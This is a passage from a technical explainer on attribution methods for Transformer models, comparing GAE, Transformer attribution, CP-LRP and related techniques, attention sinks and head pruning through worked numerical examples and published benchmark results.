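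GAE, short for "generic attention-model explainability", removes the relevance pass. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=\frac1H\sum_h\left(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\odot A^{(l,h)}\right)^+,\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(l)}R.$$

The table $R$ starts as the identity, and the update runs from the lowest block to the highest. The result is again a product of the terms $I+\bar A^{(l)}$. GAE uses only the attention maps and their gradients, so it does not need an LRP rule for every layer. It also has update rules for models in which text attends to images or a decoder attends to an encoder.

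### How the gradient filters heads

The gradient of an attention weight depends on the value that the weight multiplies and on the effect of the head's output on the class score. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ji}}=\sum_p V_{ip}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial O_{jp}}.$$

If the head's output has no effect on the chosen class, every $\partial y/\partial O_{jp}$ is zero and the whole map contributes nothing to the token scores. A single entry also contributes nothing if the token's value vector is zero, however large its attention weight is.

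In a block with two heads, one head might attend mainly to "charming" and strongly affect the "positive" logit, while the other attends mainly to [SEP] and barely affects it.

| | "charming" | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|
| Influential head: attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Influential head: gradient | 5 | 0 |
| Other head: attention weight | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Other head: gradient | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average attention | 0.45 | 0.55 |
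| Average of gradient times attention | 2.005 | 0.0225 |

Averaging attention across heads ranks [SEP] first, but using the gradient reverses the order without anyone having to label the second head as irrelevant. Chefer and colleagues say they use gradients because heads differ in importance and a simple average therefore distorts the map.

The filter responds to an effect on the logit, whether or not the attention pattern makes sense to a reader. A head that attends to [SEP] and changes the logit passes through it. A head whose values would all contribute the same amount also passes, because its gradients are not zero. Yet moving that head's attention from one token to another would leave the output unchanged, since the weights must still sum to one.

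The chain rule also connects GAE to CP-LRP. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives

$$A_{ji}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\left(O_{jp}\frac{\partial y}{\partial O_{jp}}\right).$$

If the gradient above the head follows the LRP rules, the term in brackets is the relevance of the head's output, and the right-hand side is exactly the relevance that CP-LRP sends from token $j$ to token $i$ through this head. GAE uses an ordinary gradient, so LayerNorm and the activation functions above the head can make its values differ from those of CP-LRP. The larger differences arise because GAE then removes negative values and multiplies the blocks.

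### What happens to negative evidence

In the last section's example, "charming but overlong", a head had the weights 0.75 and 0.25 and the values 4 and −4. Its output and relevance were both 2. The gradients of the two weights are therefore 4 and −4, and GAE multiplies each weight by its gradient to get 3 and −1. It keeps the 3 but replaces the −1 with zero, so the explanation doesn't show the effect of "overlong".

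Transformer attribution can turn negative evidence into positive evidence. Its relevance pass assigns 1.5 to the weight on "charming" and −0.5 to the weight on "overlong". Multiplying by the gradients gives 4 × 1.5 = 6 for "charming" and (−4) × (−0.5) = 2 for "overlong". The minus signs cancel, so "overlong" counts in favour of "positive".

Both methods remove negative products before averaging the heads. If one head contributes +3 through a word and another contributes −3 through the same word, the effects cancel in the model, but GAE still gives an average of 1.5. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for giving high scores where contributions should have cancelled, but their own formula only reduces this problem.

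### What the product of maps leaves out

The product contains one number for each pair of tokens and no separate term for the feed-forward parts, though those parts can affect the gradients and, in Transformer attribution, the relevance. LRP keeps track of every entry in a token's vector, while the product does not show which entries a later head used.

Suppose a Transformer has one attention head per block. In a lower block, information passes from "charming" to "journey", and in an upper block, only that information passes from "journey" to [CLS]. If this route adds 0.3 to the logit, CP-LRP assigns 0.3 to "charming" and nothing to "journey".

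In GAE, gradient times attention is 0.3 at both steps, because removing either step would remove the whole contribution. The product gives "charming" 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. "Journey" receives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 through the identity matrix, although the model used nothing from its original vector. The method counts the effect on the logit twice along the longer route and gives the wrong word the most credit.

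The total in the example also does not match the model's output. Because the identity matrix stays fixed, doubling the logit doubles the scores of one-step routes but quadruples those of two-step routes. The ranking of tokens can therefore depend on the scale of the logit. The LRP scores from the last section would all double, so their ranking would not change.

### Conservation by normalisation

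Transformer attribution does try to conserve relevance during its backward pass, before it forms the product of maps. When two quantities $u$ and $v$ meet at an attention product or a residual connection, the method first computes their shares $R^u$ and $R^v$ of the incoming relevance $R$. It then rescales them:

$$\bar R^u_j=R^u_j\,\frac{|\sum R^u|}{|\sum R^u|+|\sum R^v|}\cdot\frac{\sum R}{\sum R^u},$$

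and does the same for $v$. At an attention product, both unscaled shares sum to the full incoming relevance, so the normalisation simply halves them. AttnLRP later adopted the same equal split.

The effect is more harmful at a residual connection, where Chefer and colleagues introduced the normalisation to limit the inflated shares of nearly cancelling inputs. Suppose one branch's shares sum to 6 and the other's to −5, for a total of 1. The normalisation changes these sums to 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and 5/11 ≈ 0.45. They are now small and still total 1, but the branch that counted against the class now counts in its favour.

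Arras and colleagues object that the method does not conserve relevance within the attention layer and only enforces conservation artificially afterwards. They add that Achtibat and colleagues observed numerical instabilities in it despite the normalisation. The residual example supports the first objection, because correcting the total does not show whether the shares are right.

### The 2020 and 2021 tests

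Chefer and colleagues tested Transformer attribution on text with the Movie Reviews dataset from the ERASER explanation benchmark. They trained BERT on 1,600 reviews labelled positive or negative and explained its predictions on 200 test reviews. Human annotators had marked the passages that supported each label. For each method, the researchers selected the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens, in steps of 10, and compared them with the marked passages using token-F1. Token-F1 combines precision (the share of selected tokens that annotators had marked) with recall (the share of marked tokens that the method selected).

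Transformer attribution scored highest at every number of selected tokens, ahead of rollout, raw attention, partial LRP, LRP with the positive-only rule and GradCAM, a gradient method from image recognition. The paper reports the scores only as curves, on an axis from 0 to about 0.25. The low values are partly a result of the test. If annotators marked 200 tokens in a review, a method that selected 10 tokens, all correctly, would have a recall of 0.05 and a token-F1 of only about 0.10.

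The test also measures agreement with people rather than with the model. Chefer and colleagues point out that partial LRP benefited from highlighting positive and negative words in the same sentence, because annotators tended to mark whole sentences. In most of the paper's text examples, rollout focused on [SEP]. Word splitting also produced odd results, as when BERT split "joyless" into "joy" and "less" and Transformer attribution assigned the two pieces to opposite classes.

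For images, they used ViT, a Transformer that treats patches of a picture as tokens, with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With a good explanation, accuracy falls quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are. The table includes the GAE result from Chefer and colleagues, who repeated the test in 2021.

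| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Replacing the gradient with plain attention weights in Transformer attribution worsened the two results to 18.23 and 52.88, so the gradient helped by little more than one point on each measure. Partial LRP scored the same whether it explained the predicted class or the correct one, while Transformer attribution improved to 16.04 and 55.04 for the correct class.

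Chefer and colleagues concluded from the close match between GAE and Transformer attribution that LRP was unnecessary. The results suggest that the relevance factor adds little to their formula. They do not settle whether LRP as a whole is worse, because the full LRP baseline used the positive-only rule, and CP-LRP and AttnLRP did not exist yet.

Both Chefer methods are still standard references, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) names them as the representative methods for explaining Transformers by relevance propagation. But according to Arras and colleagues, later LRP variants performed better, with CP-LRP outperforming rollout and GAE in tests by Ali and colleagues, and AttnLRP outperforming rollout and both Chefer methods in tests by Achtibat and colleagues. The developers of each winning method ran the comparison themselves,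 although Lior Wolf co-authored both Chefer papers as well as the CP-LRP paper. Arras and colleagues left Transformer attribution out of their own benchmark because of its problems with conservation and stability.

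## What it means for attention to be irrelevant

Researchers use "irrelevant" in at least four ways, so two methods that both aim to keep irrelevant attention out of the explanation can disagree about the same head. GAE gives little weight to a head that barely affects the logit, regardless of which tokens it attends to. Mask-LRP drops heads whose function Song and colleagues could not identify, even if those heads strongly affect the logit.

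| What "irrelevant" means | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can name the head's function | Compare its attention with a list of known patterns |
| The model works as well without the head | Remove the head and measure the output |
| The attention weight is high but little information passes | Multiply the weight by the length of the value vector |
| The information affects all classes alike | Compare its effect on the logits of different classes |

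### Heads without a recognisable function

Mask-LRP keeps heads that usually attend to a grammatically related word, such as a verb's subject, or to a fixed relative position, such as the next token. Song and colleagues treat the remaining heads as irrelevant, but they admit that the origins and contents of the irrelevant information "remain obscure".

The result of this test depends on which functions are on the list. In their translation models, Voita and colleagues found a head in the first layer that attends to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, among sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent, the head attended most to that token in 66% and to one of the two rarest tokens in 83%. LRP ranked this head far above every other head in its layer. With a list of only grammatical and positional functions, the test would probably mark it as irrelevant.

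Whether a head can be labelled with a function also depends on the training data. In the subtitle model, the best head linked verbs to their subjects correctly 77% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common relative position. In a model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the figures were 45% and 35%.

Voita and colleagues also left the end-of-sentence symbol out of these counts because it is not a real word. A head can therefore count as a subject head even if it puts 0.9 of its attention on that symbol and 0.06 on the subject.

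### Heads the model can do without

Voita and colleagues wanted to know whether the heads without a recognised function were redundant or had roles that were harder to describe. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_h$:

$$\text{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\text{Concat}_h\big(g_h\cdot\text{head}_h\big)W^O .$$

Starting from a fully trained English–Russian model, they continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates:

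$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h\big(1-P(g_h=0)\big).$$

A larger λ closes more gates. The gates were random during training, but nearly all ended up fully open or fully closed, so closing a gate effectively removes its head. In the main experiment, only the encoder, which processes the source sentence, had gates. The researchers froze the decoder, which produces the translation, so that it could not take over the removed heads' functions.

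The encoder had 48 attention heads. On WMT, removing 38 of them lowered BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with human translations, by 0.15. On the subtitles, removing all but four lowered it by 0.25. Both drops are small compared with the full models' scores of 29.6 and 32.4.

Pruning generally removed heads with recognised functions last. When 17 heads remained, every function that Voita and colleagues had identified was still present. This is good evidence for Song and colleagues' idea that heads with recognisable functions tend to matter, at least in translation.

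However, the encoder kept learning while its heads were removed, and the remaining heads changed. Some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows that a translation model can work with few heads, but not that the other 38 contributed nothing to the output of the original model, which is the one an explanation has to describe.

BLEU is also an average over many sentences. A head that matters in only one sentence out of a hundred hardly changes the score, even though someone may want to explain that sentence.

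Even removing a head from an unchanged model can miss real evidence. Suppose one head passes on 2 units of evidence from "charming", another passes on 2 units from "affecting", and a later layer caps the total at 2:

$$\min(2,\;h_1+h_2)=2 .$$

Removing either head alone leaves the result at 2, but removing both reduces it to 0. Both heads therefore carry real evidence, even though removing just one changes nothing. Something similar may happen in trained models, since Voita and colleagues found several heads that tracked the same grammatical relation.

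### High attention weights that carry little

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much a head actually moves from one token to another. They wrote the head's contribution to token $j$ as a sum of vectors,

$$\sum_i A_{ji}\,f(x_i),\qquad f(x_i)=(x_iW^V+b^V)\,W^h ,$$

and used the length $\lVert A_{ji}f(x_i)\rVert$ instead of the weight $A_{ji}$ alone. They applied this measure to all 144 heads of the small BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia.

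[CLS], [SEP], commas and periods had large attention weights, but the vectors $f(x)$ that the heads computed from them were generally small. At [SEP], the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, so the weight and the length largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.34 at [CLS], −0.25 at commas and periods, and only −0.06 at other tokens.

These results support what Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019, that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when it has nothing useful to add for a token. They had found that changing the attention weights on [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions of masked words.

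Length is an imperfect measure of influence, though. A short vector can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction, and two long vectors can cancel each other out. Kobayashi and colleagues also studied BERT before any training on sentiment, and that training might change how the model uses its special tokens.

Researchers now call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and reports sinks in language models, image models and models that combine the two. By the paper's definition, a sink must receive far more attention than its content justifies. In BERT the sinks are mainly [SEP] and [CLS], while in newer language models the sink is usually the first token.

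One explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one even when no token is useful. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that this constraint can force a model to have a sink. In the paper's task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that a sink occurs in at least one layer and at some position. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

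Ran-Milo also points to trained heads that behave like this. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code but dormant on ordinary text. Such heads are irrelevant only for some inputs, so a fixed list of irrelevant heads will sometimes be wrong about them.

### Why a sink can still affect the output

In the earlier example, [SEP] had a value of zero but still suppressed "charming" by taking attention away from it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the effect as an implicit gate. If the sink $s$ has a value of about zero, the head's output is

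$$O_j\approx(1-A_{js})\sum_{i\neq s}\frac{A_{ji}}{1-A_{js}}\,V_i .$$

The sum is what the head would output without the sink, and the factor in front scales it down. When the weight on the sink rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the other tokens contribute a fifth as much as before.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in trained image Transformers. They distinguished two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, while a broadcast sink has one of ordinary length and passes nearly the same information to many tokens.

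They proved a bound on the first kind. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the sink and its output has a length of at most $\delta$, then

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 95% of the attention on the sink, a longest value of 1 and an output no longer than 0.01, the sink's value can be at most about 0.06 long.

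DINOv2-G, a large image model, had both kinds of sink. The no-op sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The broadcast sinks were mostly in deeper layers. Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks and measured the effect on the model's final image representations. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero made little difference, but removing the attention to it disrupted the representations. The representations were also sensitive to removing the broadcast sinks' contribution.

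*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a related experiment on language models. The researchers trained a model on text that always began with a special start token, then removed the token for testing. The sink almost vanished, and the validation loss, which measures prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Another model, trained without a fixed start token, formed its sink on whatever token came first, and its loss was about 2.7 with or without the start token. The first model clearly depended on the start token, even though the token had little content. Some of its increase in loss may have come from the unfamiliar input, since it had never seen text without the token during training.

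### Information that does not favour one class

Information can also reach the logits without affecting the choice between classes. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review a logit of 5 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", and the word "film" adds 2 to both. Without "film" the logits would be 3 and −1. The difference is 4 either way, so the probabilities do not change.

An LRP explanation of the "positive" logit can correctly assign 2 to "film", because the word raised that logit. But the score is misleading as an explanation of why the model chose "positive" over "negative", because "film" also contributes 2 to the "negative" logit. With the ε-rule, one can instead start the backward pass from the difference between the two logits. The two contributions then cancel, and "film" receives zero.

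Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, try to remove such information by subtraction. Their method builds on AttCAT, an earlier method that multiplies each token's vectors by their gradients and by attention weights. Contrast-CAT first subtracts the vectors of a reference text:

$$I_i=\sum_{l}w_i^{(l)}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial a_{ip}^{(l)}}\Big(a_{ip}^{(l)}-r_{ip}^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $f_c$ is the score for class $c$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after block $l$, $r_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at the same position in the reference text, and $w_i^{(l)}$ is the average attention to the token. The reference is a training text with a model score below 0.001 for class $c$. Features that both texts share, such as those typical of film reviews, should cancel.

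The method uses 30 references per class to produce 30 explanations of each text. It then removes the top tokens of each explanation one by one and records how far the model's probability for the class falls. The final average includes only explanations whose average drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

Han and colleagues tested the method on a BERT classifier with AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), the average drop in the model's confidence after removing the tokens that an explanation ranks highest. They also compared the token rankings for two different classes. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method ranks the tokens identically whichever class it is explaining. The results for SST-2 include the following:

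| Method | AOPC (higher is better) | Rank correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.329 | 1.00 |
| Full LRP | 0.310 | 0.712 |
| Partial LRP | 0.400 | 0.957 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.432 | 0.342 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | below 0.05 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | below 0.05 |

Across four review datasets, Contrast-CAT's AOPC was on average 1.30 times that of the best competitor. The score depended on the choice of reference. On SST-2, random references gave an AOPC of 0.433, slightly lower than that of AttCAT, which uses no reference. References from the same class gave only 0.089, presumably because subtracting them removed the evidence for that class.

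These numbers probably overstate the benefit of subtraction. The selection step keeps the explanations whose top tokens lower the model's probability most, and AOPC measures almost the same thing. The paper's description suggests that the version with random references skipped this step, so the gap between 0.433 and 0.654 may partly come from the selection. AttCAT's rank correlation was already below 0.05, so rank correlation does not show that subtraction made the explanations more class-specific.

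The value of 0.712 for full LRP also does not show how class-specific LRP is in general. Han and colleagues attribute this baseline to Ding and colleagues' 2017 work on translation, whose attention rule breaks conservation, and they did not test CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Contrast-CAT filters the vectors of whole tokens, so its results do not identify any particular head as irrelevant.

### A position is not the word written there

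In the review "it's a charming and often affecting journey", a head that attends from [CLS] to "a" may be relevant even though it looks irrelevant. A lower block may have moved information from "charming" to that position, as with "journey" in the rollout example, and the head may be passing that information on.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, developed a method called ALTI to estimate how much of each input token a position contains. They split the output $y_j$ of a block's attention part, including the residual connection and LayerNorm, into one vector $T_j(x_i)$ for each token plus a constant. A token counts for more the closer its vector is to the output:

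$$c_{ji}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\lVert y_j\rVert_1-\lVert y_j-T_j(x_i)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\lVert y_j\rVert_1-\lVert y_j-T_j(x_k)\rVert_1\big)} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. ALTI then multiplies the tables $c$ across the layers, as rollout does with attention weights. Ferrando and colleagues chose this distance because the length of a vector ignores its direction and can depend mostly on a few unusually large entries.

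On SST-2 with BERT, removing the tokens that ALTI ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.317, compared with 0.074 for rollout and 0.223 for the best gradient method tested. Estimating the mixture from the vectors therefore identified influential words far better than using attention weights alone.

Still, ALTI can miss part of the mixture. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−1, 1), which add up to (2, 1). The first vector is at a distance of 2 from the output and the second at a distance of 3. Because the entries of the output also sum to 3, ALTI gives the second token no share and the first token all of it, even though the second token supplied the entire second entry.

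ALTI also measures how much information moved but not its content, so it cannot show that a position holds sentiment. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared its own attribution method with several others on film reviews, using Llama-3.1-8B. An explanation scores higher if the model keeps its answer when given only the top-ranked tokens and loses it when they are removed. Tracing where information went did not reliably identify the tokens that the answer depended on. Rollout scored 7.14 and Information Flow Routes, a newer mixing method, scored −0.51, compared with 1.49 for random rankings and 30.17 for the paper's own method.

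A head that attends to "a" does not necessarily carry hidden sentiment. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's vectors $f(x)$ tend to be shorter for common words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its vector. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the original token from BERT's later layers with high accuracy, so a position usually keeps much of the information about its own word. To test a particular head, one could replace "charming" with a neutral word and check whether the vector at "a" and the head's effect on the logit both change.

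### Irrelevant to the model or to a person

Whether a head has a recognisable function depends on what people know about it. Removing heads, measuring value vectors and comparing classes are instead attempts to find out what the model used, although each can miss something. This difference matters for LRP because an explanation is unfaithful only if its scores misrepresent what affected the model's decision, so assigning relevance to something that merely looks irrelevant to a person is not an error.

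An error in an explanation is harder to notice when it matches what the reader expects. Suppose a review reads "charming, 9/10" and the classifier used only the rating. An explanation that highlights "charming" would be unfaithful, but it would look sensible to almost any reader.

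## How irrelevant attention distorts the relevance scores

Song and colleagues argue that relevance from heads without a grammatical or positional function confuses the token scores. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. The logit is the sum of what all the heads deliver to [CLS] and what [CLS] already held.
2. Conservation requires LRP to distribute the whole logit over the tokens.
3. Each head passes its share of the relevance to the tokens it attends to.
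4. Some heads attend to tokens that have nothing to do with the label.
5. These heads therefore pull relevance away from the tokens that decided the label.

### Whether the steps hold

The sum in step 1 is exact for a simplified Transformer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, wrote the output of a network without feed-forward parts as a sum over paths, where each path picks one head per block or skips the block through the residual connection. Leaving out biases,

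$$X^{(L)}=\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L}A^{(L,h_L)}\cdots A^{(1,h_1)}\;X\;W^{(1,h_1)}\cdots W^{(L,h_L)} .$$

Here $X$ holds the input vectors, $A^{(l,h)}$ is a head's attention map, and $W^{(l,h)}$ combines the head's value matrix with its slice of the output matrix. If a path skips block $l$, then $h_l=0$ and both matrices are the identity. With twelve blocks of twelve heads there are $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion. One of them skips every block, and 144 pass through exactly one head. BERT also has nonlinear feed-forward parts, so the sum holds there only after LRP replaces them with linear approximations.

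Step 2 needs qualification because biases and the softmax rule can absorb relevance. Some relevance also belongs to a token's position rather than its word. Transformers usually encode this position by adding a positional embedding to each input vector. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) measured the share of relevance that ends on these embeddings in DeiT, a family of image Transformers. It was 16.75% in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

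Step 3 is only roughly true, because CP-LRP divides a head's relevance among tokens in proportion to attention weight times value. If a head puts 90% of its attention on a [SEP] token whose value is zero, that token receives no relevance from the head.

The real difficulty is step 5. Suppose the heads contribute $c_1, c_2, \dots$ directly to the logit $f$. The ε-rule, with a negligible stabiliser, gives head $h$

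$$R_h=\frac{c_h}{f}\,f=c_h .$$

The other heads do not appear in the result. If another head raises the logit from 2 to 3 by attending to [SEP], then [SEP] receives 1 and "charming" keeps its 2. Conservation still holds because the total relevance also rises to 3. If the scores are rescaled to sum to one, the share of "charming" falls from 100% to 67%, but its score relative to the other words stays the same.

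The positive-only rule gives

$$R_h=\frac{c_h^{+}}{\sum_k c_k^{+}}\,f .$$

Under this rule, every head with a positive contribution enlarges the denominator, while heads with negative contributions reduce $f$ but receive none of the loss. The heads therefore compete for a limited amount of relevance, as step 5 requires. Song and colleagues use this rule, so their argument applies better to their method than to LRP in general.

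### A constructed example with three heads

This example uses invented numbers to separate the effect of the heads from the effect of the rule. [CLS] attends to three tokens, and three heads contribute directly to the logit for "positive".

| | Attention to "charming" | Attention to "the" | Attention to [SEP] | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +2 from "charming" |
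| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +3 from [SEP] |
| Head 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3 from [SEP] |

All the other values are zero, and [CLS] adds nothing of its own. The logit is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. With the attention weights held fixed, removing "charming" lowers the logit to 0, and removing [SEP] leaves it at 2. The methods from the earlier sections give these scores:

| Method | "charming" | "the" | [SEP] |
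|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, attention fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-rule (CP-LRP) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average attention | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| GAE, before adding the identity | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |

The ε-rule sends +3 and −3 to [SEP], where they cancel, so [SEP] receives no net relevance from the two heads. You et al. note that LRP and leave-one-out agree in linear cases like this one. The positive-only rule drops head 3 and divides the logit of 2 in proportion to the remaining contributions, 2 and 3, which ranks [SEP] first. Averaging attention also ranks [SEP] first, because two of the three heads attend to it and the average ignores what each head contributes to the logit. GAE sets the −3 to zero before averaging the heads, so nothing cancels the +3.

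Heads 2 and 3 cause the error only in combination with the rule. Every method in the table would rank "charming" first without these heads, and the ε-rule does so even with them. Changing the rule or leaving both heads out of the explanation could remove the error, but leaving out only head 3 would make the ε-rule wrong as well, since [SEP] would then have a relevance of 3.

### When a high score on [SEP] is correct

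Now suppose that head 3 attends mainly to "the" and its −3 comes from there. The logit is still 2, but the ε-rule gives 2 to "charming", −3 to "the" and 3 to [SEP]. A reader would probably find this explanation distorted, since the scores of "the" and [SEP] are larger in magnitude than that of "charming", the only word with any sentiment.

The explanation is still correct. Removing the contribution from [SEP] lowers the logit from 2 to −1, a larger drop than the loss of "charming" would cause. The model may compute its answer in a strange way, but an explanation that left this out would be less faithful.

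Removing both "the" and [SEP] leaves the logit at 2, so one could argue that they cancel each other and that "charming" decides the outcome. The scores reflect this cancellation too, because 3 and −3 add up to zero. Leave-one-out and the ε-rule give the effect of removing one token, and in this linear example, summing the two scores gives the effect of removing both.

The positive-only rule gives 0.8 to "charming" and 1.2 to [SEP] in both this case and the previous one, although removing [SEP] changes nothing in one case and reverses the sign of the logit in the other. Its high score for [SEP] therefore doesn't show that the token mattered.

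The same pattern can occur within a single head. If a head receives contributions of +3 from [SEP] and −3 from "the", its output and total relevance are both zero. The gradient version of the ε-rule still assigns 3 and −3 to the two tokens, which matches leave-one-out. The explicit version with a stabiliser multiplies each contribution by zero relevance, so it assigns nothing to either token. Under the exact signed rule, a head is therefore harmless when every token's contribution is zero, but it may still matter when nonzero contributions sum to zero.

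### Small denominators

Cancelling heads can also cause problems for a signed rule when its denominators become small. Chefer and colleagues illustrate this with a residual connection whose two branches contribute $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, which sum to 1. For $a=5$ and a relevance of 1, the branches receive about 148 and −147.

These scores are the actual contributions, even though they look wrong. Removing the first branch would lower the sum by 148. More generally, a small denominator does no harm if every step follows the ε-rule without a stabiliser, because the modified gradient gives the same scores without dividing.

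The division distorts the scores when an entry's relevance is out of proportion to the denominator. Leaving a bias out of the denominator can cause this. Suppose a neuron receives 0.1 from "charming", +3 from [SEP] and −3 from "the", and has a bias of 2, so its output is 2.1. If its relevance is also 2.1, the ordinary ε-rule gives the three inputs scores of 0.1, 3 and −3 and assigns the remaining 2 to the bias. Without the bias, the denominator is only 0.1, and the scores become 2.1, 63 and −63.

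All three scores are 21 times too large. Their order within this neuron does not change, but the neuron can outweigh others whose scores for the right words are of ordinary size. Heads whose contributions largely cancel make this more likely, because they add large terms to the sum without increasing it. Clipping or rescaling the inflated scores can then turn a numerical problem into a wrong ranking, as when Chefer and colleagues' normalisation gave a negative branch a positive share.

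### Attention by default

Softmax attention can also spread relevance to tokens without evidence that they are relevant. When the logits are equal, softmax gives the tokens equal weights, which You et al. call a structural bias. They argue that LRP then distributes relevance evenly, even if leave-one-out would give each token a score near zero.

That argument also needs a condition on the values, because the relevance passing through them depends on the values themselves as well as the attention weights. A token with a value of zero receives none of this relevance, however evenly the head attends. The relevance spreads evenly when the values are also similar, for example when every position holds a copy of the same information. Removing any one token may then change the output little, because the other copies can replace it, but LRP still divides the relevance among them all. Whether this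 is an error depends on whether the explanation is meant to show which tokens supplied the information or what would happen if one of them were removed.

### How errors accumulate over layers

A small error in each block can become a large one by the time the relevance reaches the input. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the relevance on the right tokens moves to wrong tokens in every block and never returns. After $L$ blocks, the fraction still in the right place is

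$$(1-p)^L .$$

With twelve blocks and $p=5\%$, 54% is left. With $p=10\%$, only 28% is left. These rates are invented, and the formula depends on several assumptions:

- The same fraction strays in every block.
- The stray relevance never cancels.
- No later step brings it back.

The last assumption is the least realistic. In the rollout example, a lower block had moved information from "charming" to the position of "journey". Relevance at "journey" in the middle of the network is then on its way to the right word, and only looks misplaced if one stops there. Even relevance that really has strayed may return by accident. If wrong tokens send relevance back at the same rate as they receive it, the remaining fraction becomes

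$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2p)^L ,$$

which is 64% for a rate of 5% and 53% for a rate of 10%.

Residual connections slow the accumulation of misplaced relevance because relevance that passes through them stays at the same token. Suppose the heads misplace 20% of the relevance that reaches them. If the residual connection carries three quarters of the relevance in each block, the heads receive only a quarter and misplace 5% of the total. If it carries half, as rollout assumes, they misplace 10%. After twelve blocks, 54% of the relevance would be in the right place in the first case and 28% in the second.

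The number of heads along a path therefore matters more than the number of blocks. Dong and colleagues give a reason to expect short paths to dominate. They proved that, under a bound on the weights, attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward parts make the vectors of all tokens converge to the same vector, at a rate doubly exponential in depth. So a path through many heads can preserve few differences between tokens. They also observed this collapse in common Transformers after removing the residual connections and feed-forward parts.

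If most of the logit comes from paths with one or two heads, relevance can be misdirected only once or twice. With a 20% loss per head, 80% would remain after one head and 64% after two. However, the proof concerns forward-pass vectors, so it does not establish how relevance in a trained BERT splits between short and long paths.

The calculation also treats relevance as either correctly placed or misplaced, which suits methods with only positive scores. With a signed rule, +5 units sent to [SEP] in one block can cancel −5 units sent there in another, and in a purely linear network no relevance is misplaced.

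### Why positive-only explanations can lose the class

Under the positive-only rule, depth can also make the explanations of different classes more and more alike. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced this to the absence of negative numbers. For a given input, applying the rule to one layer means multiplying the relevance vector by a matrix:

$$r_l=Z_l^{+}\,r_{l+1}.$$

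The entries of $Z_l^{+}$ are the shares that the rule assigns, so none is negative. Propagating relevance through the whole network multiplies these matrices into $C=Z_1^{+}Z_2^{+}\cdots Z_n^{+}$, and the explanation is $Cv$, where $v$ is the relevance at the output. Only $v$ depends on the class being explained.

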